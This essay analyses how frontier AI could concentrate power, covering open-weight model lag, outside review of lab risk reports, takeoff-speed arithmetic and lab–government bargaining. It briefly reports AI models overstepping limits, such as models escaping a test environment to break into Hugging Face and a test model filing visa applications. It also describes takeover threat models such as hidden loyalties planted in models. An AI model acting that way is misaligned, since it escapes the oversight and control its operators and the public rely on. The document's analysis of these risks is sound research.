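Open-weight models are a convenient way to measure how quickly knowledge gets out through all these leaks combined. Once anyone can download a model with a certain capability, no lab has that capability to itself, however the knowledge got out.

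Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between an open-weight model's release and the earlier date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a broad index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, by which time the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day every day until the next open release, so any single figure depends a lot on the date it was measured.

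Most other estimates of the gap are a little larger. Epoch AI's average for all of 2026 is somewhat longer than the three months it calculated earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only computer security. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

| What the comparison covers | Lag of open-weight models |
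|---|---|
| Broad index, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| Broad index, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of task a model can finish (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Computer security (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

The difference between the last two rows suggests that some open-weight developers tune their models to public tests, and that the shorter lags understate how far behind they are. Even so, the gap with closed models has narrowed over the long run. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scores each model relative to the best of its era, because old tests become too easy. On that scale, Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o.

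An average can also hide a large gap in one dangerous skill. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was only 95 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a joint British and American government test of hacking ability in July 2026, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 41 real flaws in a browser component, whereas the best closed models averaged about twenty. K3 got all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and the best closed models in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results from those models.

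None of these measures counts unreleased models. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For example, if Anthropic had been using Fable 5.1 internally for two months before its release, the true gap on 3 December would have been about five months instead of three.

A group that matches a frontier model may still lack the frontier lab's computing power and user feedback. A university with the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro might run a few copies, while a lab with large data centres can run a huge number on one problem. Closed labs can also keep training their models on feedback from paying users, which Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats as a possible source of lasting advantage. A developer that gives its weights away doesn't see how most people use them.

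A frontier lab's exclusive hold on a general capability probably lasts three to ten months, plus however long the lab used the model in private. That is too short for the lab to gain power over others, unless a lot can change in that time.

### What outsiders can see

Outside reviewers see far more than the public does, but mostly on terms the labs set. In October 2026 METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

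The reviewers tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

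The same thing happened with the speed of research. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under double, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above double plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

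METR's access has improved since then. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR staff would get nearly the same internal access as its own risk team, and that it could not veto the risk analysis they publish. However, Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the study behind the estimate of a doubling, was published without most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions and state that the redactions mattered, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

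Elected politicians have seen less than METR has. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full study on 27 November. The company's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, said the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that frontier companies put competition ahead of public safety.

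Governments have their own technical staff, such as the British and American institutes that tested Kimi K3. Anyone can test Kimi K3 because it is an open-weight model, but an institute needs a lab's cooperation to test an unreleased one. It's also unclear how much labs must report when something goes wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Onwurah was still asking the minister what reporting requirements applied to such an incident and whether they were adequate.

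### The case for secrecy and the open-science reply

Labs have good reasons to keep some things secret. The strongest is that others could misuse a model's weights. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can recall every copy. Safeguards built into an open model may not help much. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government test. Standard practice in computer security is also to keep a software flaw secret until its maker has fixed it.

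The case for hiding training methods is more mixed. Anthropic wants to avoid speeding up other developers, which protects its revenue and might also make the race less dangerous. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these motives explains the secrecy.

An essay on Konwinski's site responds with a case for open science. It accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but argues that a few companies shouldn't decide who may work on it. It says that "safety is error correction", and that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge mistakes in the open. It proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, where scientists could work near the frontier without joining a lab. The commons wouldn't match the largest labs' budgets, according to the essay, but scarcity might push researchers towards ideas the labs have missed.

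Error correction works well when people survive the errors and can undo them. Regulators can ground a bad aircraft design, but nobody can recall a dangerous model after thousands of people have downloaded it. Error correction is therefore a much better argument for opening up research on how models work and fail than for releasing the weights of every model.

Cotra makes a narrower proposal, that labs and outside investigators publish as much of the evidence about risk as they can, so that other scientists can judge the risk themselves instead of trusting a verdict. Labs could then copy each other's safety practices, researchers with no stake in going faster could join the argument over standards, and labs would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. However, the most informative evidence about how fast a lab is moving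 may also reveal how it does so, as METR found at Anthropic.

That is a reason not to publish the full study, but a weaker reason not to share it with Byrne's committee in confidence. Every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, but Anthropic had already let METR's staff see the material.

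## What changes and what stays the same at different takeoff speeds

When a lab has a new capability to itself for three to ten months, the power it gains depends on how much AI improves in that time. If progress is slow, the followers' AI is nearly as good as the leader's. If progress is very fast, a lab three months ahead could have AI far better than any human expert while its followers have only a good research assistant.

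### How a lead in time becomes a lead in capability

If capability doubles every d weeks and a follower is L weeks behind the leader on the same path, the leader is 2^(L/d) times as capable, because it is L/d doublings ahead. If capability doubles every 26 weeks, a 13-week lead is half a doubling, which makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every two weeks, the same lead is six and a half doublings, which makes the leader about 90 times as capable.

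| Capability doubles every | 4-week lead | 13-week lead | 26-week lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 13 weeks | 1.2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 weeks | 2 | 9.5 | 90 |
| 2 weeks | 4 | 90 | 8,192 |

One common measure of AI capability is the length of the tasks a model can reliably finish, based on how long they would take a person. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that this length was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave similar estimates of 4 and 4.5 months. With a four-month doubling time, a lab 13 weeks ahead of a rival can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long, compared with 1.3 times as long with a seven-month doubling time.

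Power isn't proportional to these ratios. A model that can finish tasks 1.7 times as long isn't 1.7 times as useful to an army. A small overall gap can also hide a large one in a single skill, as it did with Kimi K3's hacking. In security, where an attack either works or doesn't, even a small overall lead could matter a lot.

### Growth that speeds itself up

If AI capabilities double at a constant rate, the ratio between the leader's and follower's capabilities stays the same as long as the follower remains a fixed number of weeks behind. If AI speeds up AI research, each doubling might come sooner than the last, and the ratio would then grow even with the same lag.

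For example, suppose the leader's capability first doubles in 26 weeks and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, along a smooth curve that goes to infinity at week 52. A follower is on the same curve, 13 weeks behind. At week 39, the leader has reached 4 times its starting capability and the follower 2 times, so the ratio between them is 2. At week 51, the leader is at 52 and the follower at 3.7, a ratio of 14. In general, the ratio is 1 + L/r, where L is the follower's lag in weeks and r is the number of weeks left until week 52.

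Growth can't actually reach infinity, so something has to slow it first. A lab can't get more chips just by having its AI think harder, since somebody has to manufacture them. i-SCOOP's *From AGI to ASI*, which summarises a Google DeepMind report on paths to superintelligence, notes that even fully automated researchers would have to run experiments and wait for physical results. These limits could make self-improvement level off instead of accelerating.

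This kind of bottleneck can severely limit how much AI speeds up research. If researchers spend 30% of a project waiting for experiments, and AI does everything else ten times faster, the whole project goes only 2.7 times as fast. Infinitely fast AI would raise that to 3.3 times. But better researchers also choose better experiments, so the waiting time could shrink.

Leaks also limit the lead, by reducing L. With capability doubling every two weeks, a rival that steals a four-week-old model goes from 90 times behind to 4 times behind. The rival would need to keep stealing models, though, because without the leader's methods it would soon fall behind again.

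If growth levels off, the follower reaches the same ceiling 13 weeks after the leader. A lab with an enormous advantage might therefore have only about three months to turn it into something more lasting, such as weapons, a monopoly on chips or control of a government.

### Whether one company could outmatch governments

Developers already use AI to find flaws in their software before attackers with AI do. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) expects auditors, police forces and eventually armies to depend on AI for protection in the same way. As long as several companies sell similar systems, a government that distrusts one system can use another to check it. Cotra notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years.

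She argues that in a fast takeoff, those few months could give one company AI vastly more powerful than anyone else's. No rival system could then check it, and people might have to rely on "*Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude."

Cotra describes two ways the company could use this position. It could sell its AI to the police and the military after training it to obey the chief executive instead of the ordinary chain of command. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. To prevent this, she suggests one rule on giving outsiders access to internal models and another on training models to obey the law.

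The first route doesn't require a fast takeoff, since a company could hide a loyalty in a model at any time. But a fast takeoff would make the loyalty harder to detect, because a rival's much weaker model probably couldn't find it. The second route depends much more on speed, because the company would have to design, build and test weapons before its competitors caught up or the government stepped in.

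Governments could step in fairly simply, because a frontier lab runs on data centres that have known addresses and use a lot of electricity. Anthropic obeyed Washington's June order, but a company with its own weapons might not. Officials would therefore have to act early, but they might not know how capable the company's internal models were. Cotra's argument is therefore strongest if the takeoff is both fast and secret.

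A reader, Linch, commented on Cotra's essay that governments would more likely nationalise the AI companies, partly or fully. The president's officials could then decide the models' goals and release dates. Nationalisation would address the worry about a company overpowering a state, but it would leave at least as much power in very few hands.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could reach the same dominance through economic growth, without attacking anyone. Today an economy can't simply use its output to buy more workers. If AI and robots could do all the work, an economy could spend its output on more of them, and they would produce more output to spend on still more, so the growth rate would keep rising. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI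 to speed up growth significantly.

He models this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. The curve has the same shape as the self-accelerating one above, except that here a bigger economy also grows faster from the start. If two blocs produce 60% and 40% of world output and exchange neither goods nor ideas, the smaller grows from 40 to 60 while the larger doubles from 60 to 120. When the larger reaches 600, the smaller is at 100, and the larger bloc's share has risen from 60% to 86%.

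Davidson considers several objections to this model:

- *Trade.* The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If everyone else traded together they would be the larger bloc, and they would outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half. Davidson thinks AI could get it there, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies already have more than half between them.
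- *Self-sufficiency.* No country can make every part of an advanced chip alone. A sudden end to trade might cut everybody's output to a third for a while, in one of Davidson's examples. A government that expected to dominate the world economy soon afterwards might accept that.
- *Copying.* Countries behind the frontier can adopt inventions that the leader worked hard to make. Davidson finds this the most convincing objection.

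His reason is that AI would be most valuable when it works with factories, raw materials and people, most of which are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to help a German firm build robots in its existing factories, and those robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. In the version he thinks most likely, the United States and its allies would extend their chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had taken over the American government might also try.

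American policy currently fits Davidson's argument in some ways and conflicts with it in others. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, and describes a plan to establish "global dominance through technology exports." Exports would bring in money and make other countries depend on American technology, but they would also give those countries the machines and know-how that, in Davidson's argument, the leader must keep. The June order came closer to meeting that condition.

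A commenter on the LessWrong version of Davidson's essay argues that a fast takeoff would solve the copying problem, because once AI does all the research, no human employees would know the secrets and no human spies could join the company. With a long enough head start, the commenter thinks, even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked or embargoed it. This is a decent argument about research secrets, but a foreign customer could still take a robot apart to copy it.

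Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The world's productive physical capital, such as factories and machines, is worth about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion of it and had nine months before rivals caught up would need to double its stock every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson originally estimated a doubling time of about a year, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion. He later raised the odds because the company's AI might by then be far beyond human level, but he still considers the whole scenario unlikely.

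### If no lab pulls ahead

In a slow takeoff, a 13-week lead might be worth a ratio of 1.4 or less. No lab could overpower a government, and no country could rely on a few months' head start to outgrow the rest. Some of the picture survives anyway:

| Claim | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff | Does it need speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few labs can reach the frontier | Costs still keep the number small | The number might fall to one | No |
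| Labs know things others do not | Followers soon have something similar | A few months' secrecy could be decisive | Mostly |
| Governments and labs depend on each other | Ties build up through years of contracts | A government may have to make a deal, or take over a lab, within weeks | No |
| AI replaces the people whose cooperation power requires | Job by job | Many jobs at once, where machines are available | No, but it needs very capable AI |
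| Existing checks fail to adapt | They have time but might not use it | They may have no time | Partly |

The three claims that don't depend on a fast takeoff suggest an argument that power will concentrate at any speed. High fixed costs keep the frontier to a few labs. Those labs form alliances with a few governments, which protect them and get privileged access to their models. AI gradually takes over the work of officials, soldiers and employees, so it matters less if they refuse to cooperate. The people who direct the AI gain the power that these groups lose, even if no lab ever gets more than a few months ahead.

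Stead and Hobbs's framework includes a gradual route to concentrated power, in which one lab or country gets a small advantage that reinforces itself over time. In a second, rapid route, an intelligence explosion suddenly widens the gap. In a third, someone gains control almost instantly by hacking the AI systems, giving them a hidden loyalty, or seizing them through law or force. The third route depends far more on how capable AI already is than on how quickly it is improving.

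Takeoff speed probably affects who gains power more than whether anyone does. A fast takeoff favours the lab that reaches advanced AI first, because everyone else is slow to respond. If takeoff is slow, governments have the advantage, because they already have soldiers, tax revenue and the power to make laws, and they have years to buy AI and put it to work.

### Why slow progress might spread power instead

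The opposing view is that a slow takeoff gives everyone time to catch up and respond. Researcher Richard Ngo prefers to ask how concentrated takeoff will be, rather than how fast. His spectrum runs from one organisation in one country to many organisations across many countries. This is useful because speed doesn't determine concentration. Five labs could all improve very fast together, or one government could slowly buy up everything important.

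Matthew Barnett responds to Ngo in *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*. He argues that people use "concentrated" for three separate things:

- *Development* is concentrated if a few organisations build the best models.
- *Service provision* is concentrated if a few companies host the models and sell access to them.
- *Control* is concentrated if a few people decide what the AI systems actually do.

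Barnett thinks that AI development is clearly becoming concentrated, and that service provision probably is too, but that control is still spread among many users. Someone who rents a model decides what it works on, much as someone who rents a server from Amazon decides what to run on it.

If he's right, the argument that power will concentrate at any takeoff speed fails at its last step. AI could replace many workers without giving their power to three chief executives, because mayors, shop owners, union officials and opposition parties might be directing it.

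A commenter on Barnett's post objected that the three things form a chain. Whoever builds or hosts the models can cut everyone else off during a takeoff, and the commenter expects them to. Barnett replied that hosts need revenue from their customers, and that contracts and laws could bind them too. He granted that a government that could pass a law to nationalise AI might turn out to have been in control all along.

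The events of June 2026 support the commenter's point about cutting people off. Anthropic's customers in practice controlled what Fable 5 did for them until it went offline, and their contracts didn't protect them. But they could still use other companies' models, which were nearly as good. Barnett's reply about revenue is also stronger in a slow takeoff, because a company whose AI could invent valuable new technologies every week might earn more by using it than by renting it out.

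A slow takeoff also gives people more time to respond. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argued that it would let safety researchers study something close to the AI they need to make safe, instead of guessing what it will look like. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, adds that institutions would have time to coordinate and to fix safety measures that don't work. Courts and parliaments could also use the extra time, if they notice the problem and want to act.

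A slow takeoff that starts soon might spread power less than one that starts later. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* accepts that a slow takeoff would probably involve more actors and spread powerful models more widely. But if the takeoff begins within a few years, today's top companies will probably still lead, because newcomers won't have had time to raise money and build data centres.

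Concentration at any speed therefore looks possible but far from certain. It would probably fail if some of these conditions held:

1. **Good models stay available from independent suppliers.** If open-weight models remain only a few months behind, a government or company can't cut off its opponents from AI that is nearly as good as its own.
2. **Those opponents can get enough compute.** Free weights are of limited use without chips. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, so this condition is in some doubt.
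3. **Some essential work still needs people.** If AI does 95% of the work of running a power grid but the last 5% needs engineers, the engineers can still bring it to a halt.
4. **Lawmakers divide control before AI has replaced most of the people who could refuse.** Afterwards, they may have few ways to make anyone obey them.

The first two conditions also make capable AI available to a would-be dictator, so they work only if the dictator's opponents have similar resources. The last two address the replacement of people more directly. A slow takeoff makes all four easier to meet but doesn't guarantee any of them.

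### How much AI is speeding up AI research now

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's own post put the share at under 1% in February. Humans supervised the work, and the estimate should be treated with some caution because it used ratings from Anthropic's own models.

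The share of the work Claude does is also different from how much it speeds up research. If Claude did that 26% instantly, the other 74% took as long as before, and all the work had to be done in sequence, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude presumably also helps with much of the other 74%, so the real gain could be larger.

Choosing the next step in research is harder to automate than writing code. The Next Web describes an Anthropic experiment that compared Claude with human researchers at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the researchers' judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

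Google DeepMind gave a much less dramatic account in October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to increased compute and organisational investment.

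A few weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a quite different account, calling recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, points out that Kavukcuoglu didn't claim the process runs on its own.

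Both accounts could be true if AI started helping much more during the autumn, or if it helped Google release models faster without making each one a bigger improvement than usual. The October report deserves more weight because it gave numbers, whereas "a major factor" is vague.

METR's rough estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed is the best outside evidence of a speed-up, and it strongly influenced the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. That fits METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November.

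Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers, even if those researchers were the best in the world. Simple extrapolations of current trends give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. A version of their main model that fits METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027. They also warn that if a company built such an AI soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself, which would shrink the leader's advantage.

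The AI 2027 forecasts have a mixed record. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised this to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* said their forecasts had barely changed. By November they thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Forecasts that move this much in three months could easily move again, especially when the largest reason for the change is an estimate for one company.

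Some of the people building these systems also expect the pace to change. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a statement whose signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, as well as chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It says leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", but that the resulting acceleration is hard to predict.

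Even a large acceleration from today's pace would leave the labs fairly close together at first. If the four-month doubling time fell to two months, a lab with a 13-week lead would be 2.8 times as capable as its rival, instead of 1.7 times. For the same lead to make it 90 times as capable, capability would have to double almost nine times as fast as it does at the four-month pace.

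## What labs and governments need from each other

The third of the five claims is that governments and labs come to depend on each other. This dependence is rarely equal, and the side that needs the relationship less can ask for more. While the leading labs are this close in capability, a government that falls out with one can usually turn to another.

### What each side supplies

Governments have at least six things that a frontier lab wants:

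| What governments supply | Why a lab wants it |
|---|---|
| Force | Police and counter-intelligence officers can arrest spies and thieves |
| Secrecy law | Officials can clear staff to see classified information and prosecute people who leak it |
| Permits | Data centres need land and a great deal of electricity |
| Contracts | They bring in money and reassure other customers |
| Export licences | Foreign customers bring in revenue |
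| Liability rules | Lawmakers and judges decide who pays when a model causes harm |

Labs supply governments with capable models and the expertise of the people who build them. They also promise economic growth, which politicians want for the jobs and tax revenue. Labs also know about threats that officials might otherwise miss. For example, Anthropic could see Chinese state-sponsored hackers using its coding agent in 2025 because the agent ran on Anthropic's systems.

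Few governments could build their own frontier lab. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the US government invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. American private investment in AI was more than $109 billion in 2024, or 33 times as much. The comparison leaves out defence research, but Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who think private spending on advanced AI may exceed the military research budget of nearly every country.

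Governments can use most of what they supply to punish a lab, by refusing a permit, suspending a licence or opening an investigation. A lab can do little to a government except refuse to sell to it or withhold what it knows.

### Who can afford to walk away

The mathematician John Nash published a standard model of bargaining in 1950. Each side has an outside option, which is what it would get if the talks failed. In the simplest version, each side gets the value of its outside option, and the two sides equally split whatever value the deal adds. If the deal is worth V in total, the lab's outside option is worth a, and the government's is worth b, the lab gets (V + a − b)/2.

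Suppose V is 100:

| Situation | Lab's outside option | Government's outside option | Lab gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other lab comes close | 20 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| A rival's model is nearly as good | 20 | 70 | 25 | 75 |
| The government can also damage the lab's other business | −40 | 70 | −5 | 105 |

A good rival cuts the lab's share from 60 to 25, even though the lab's own model is as good as before. In the bottom row, the lab accepts a deal in which it loses 5 because it would lose 40 by refusing.

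Competition among labs weakens each one's bargaining position with the government. If all the labs refused the same terms, the government would have almost no alternative, but each lab has a reason to take a contract that another turned down. Labs can't exploit competition between governments in the same way, because an American lab needs the US government's permission to sell to customers abroad.

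A fast takeoff could reverse this. If one lab pulled far ahead, the government would have no good substitute for it and would be back in the top row.

The model oversimplifies bargaining by assuming that both sides know each other's outside options, that they always reach a deal, and that the government can carry out its threats. Carrying out a threat may hurt the government itself, and a court may forbid it. All three assumptions failed in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

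### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides then spent months arguing about how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models. The Pentagon demanded access for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

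Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, since by the third quarter of 2026 it was taking in almost $200 million a day. But the government went much further than cancelling it. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. He also ordered military contractors to stop doing business with the company, and Trump banned its products across the government. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls the designation unprecedented and reports Anthropic's claim that it has lost the company billions of dollars in business. Anthropic still refused to drop its two limits.

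The Pentagon found it harder to do without Anthropic than its threats implied. Segal points out that the military was using Claude to support its operations in Iran when Hegseth issued the designation. In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their software for weapons and control systems by 1 September, or risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month, the contractors heard that they could ignore the order for now. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that senior officials at the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had argued that without Anthropic's Mythos model they would find it far harder to detect and patch flaws in the Pentagon's own systems. The NSA had kept its access to Mythos throughout the ban and was testing whether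 the model could break into well-protected foreign networks.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one supply chain risk designation, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

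On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted. Together, the two rulings seem to let a defence contractor buy from Anthropic as long as it doesn't use Claude in its work for the Pentagon.

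Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those who have shown no hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress had required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant a rehearing. Since 2018, that court has reversed three major rulings in which smaller panels had sided with the executive.

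So far neither side has given in. Anthropic has kept its limits and lost its military business, though parts of the government still use its models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in October that Anthropic's return was not up for discussion. The case shows that a lab can refuse a government if it has enough other customers. A lab that got a third of its revenue from the Pentagon might have given in quickly.

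Other labs have now seen what can happen to a lab that refuses. Segal thinks the Pentagon wanted to intimidate them as well as punish Anthropic. If the appeals ruling stands, the next supplier that wants to limit what the military does with its product will start from a weaker position. Anthropic makes this argument in its petition, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The argument is self-interested, but it follows fairly directly from the majority's reasoning.

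### The accord of 29 September

The White House had a better relationship with the labs as a group. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described officials and companies working secretly on safety measures, and companies proposing ideas that would allow federal contracts to continue. Members of Congress complained that the administration's approach was ad hoc.

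On 29 September Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a one-page document. Some reports list SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, instead of xAI. Duball calls the document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) call it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" in *AISN #83*, and explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

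The companies promised four things, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists as layers of protection:

1. technical controls on their models
2. internal teams to monitor safety
3. independent audits
4. oversight by the company's board

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) adds that state and federal draft rules already covered the controls and the audits. The companies therefore gave up little, and in return they got a president who could tell worried voters, five weeks before the midterm elections, that he had dealt with the problem. The accord does not rule out a later federal law.

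In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Self-regulation has an advantage here because companies can change their own standards much faster than Congress can change a law, but they can also weaken those standards just as fast.

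The accord originally had no deadlines, but the six companies agreed to some in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company should form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company also hires its own auditor, who has a reason not to be too harsh if they depend on that company for next year's fee.

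### The task force and the threat of export controls

Within a week of the signing, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026).

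The task force's first case came from Anthropic. A State Department spokesman said a model the company was testing had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Its leaders then warned every AI company to report incidents promptly and correct them properly, adding that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. Michael, a vice chair, will build a system for labs to warn the government early of hacks, security breaches and jailbreaks, in which users get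 round a model's safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The next day, Michael told The Information that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line if they didn't cooperate (*Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*). He cited past limits on exporting encryption and on letting foreign nationals use a technology, and mentioned Justice Department enforcement as another tool. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he gave Anthropic as an example, saying it refused to withdraw a jailbroken model in June and was under export controls within two hours.

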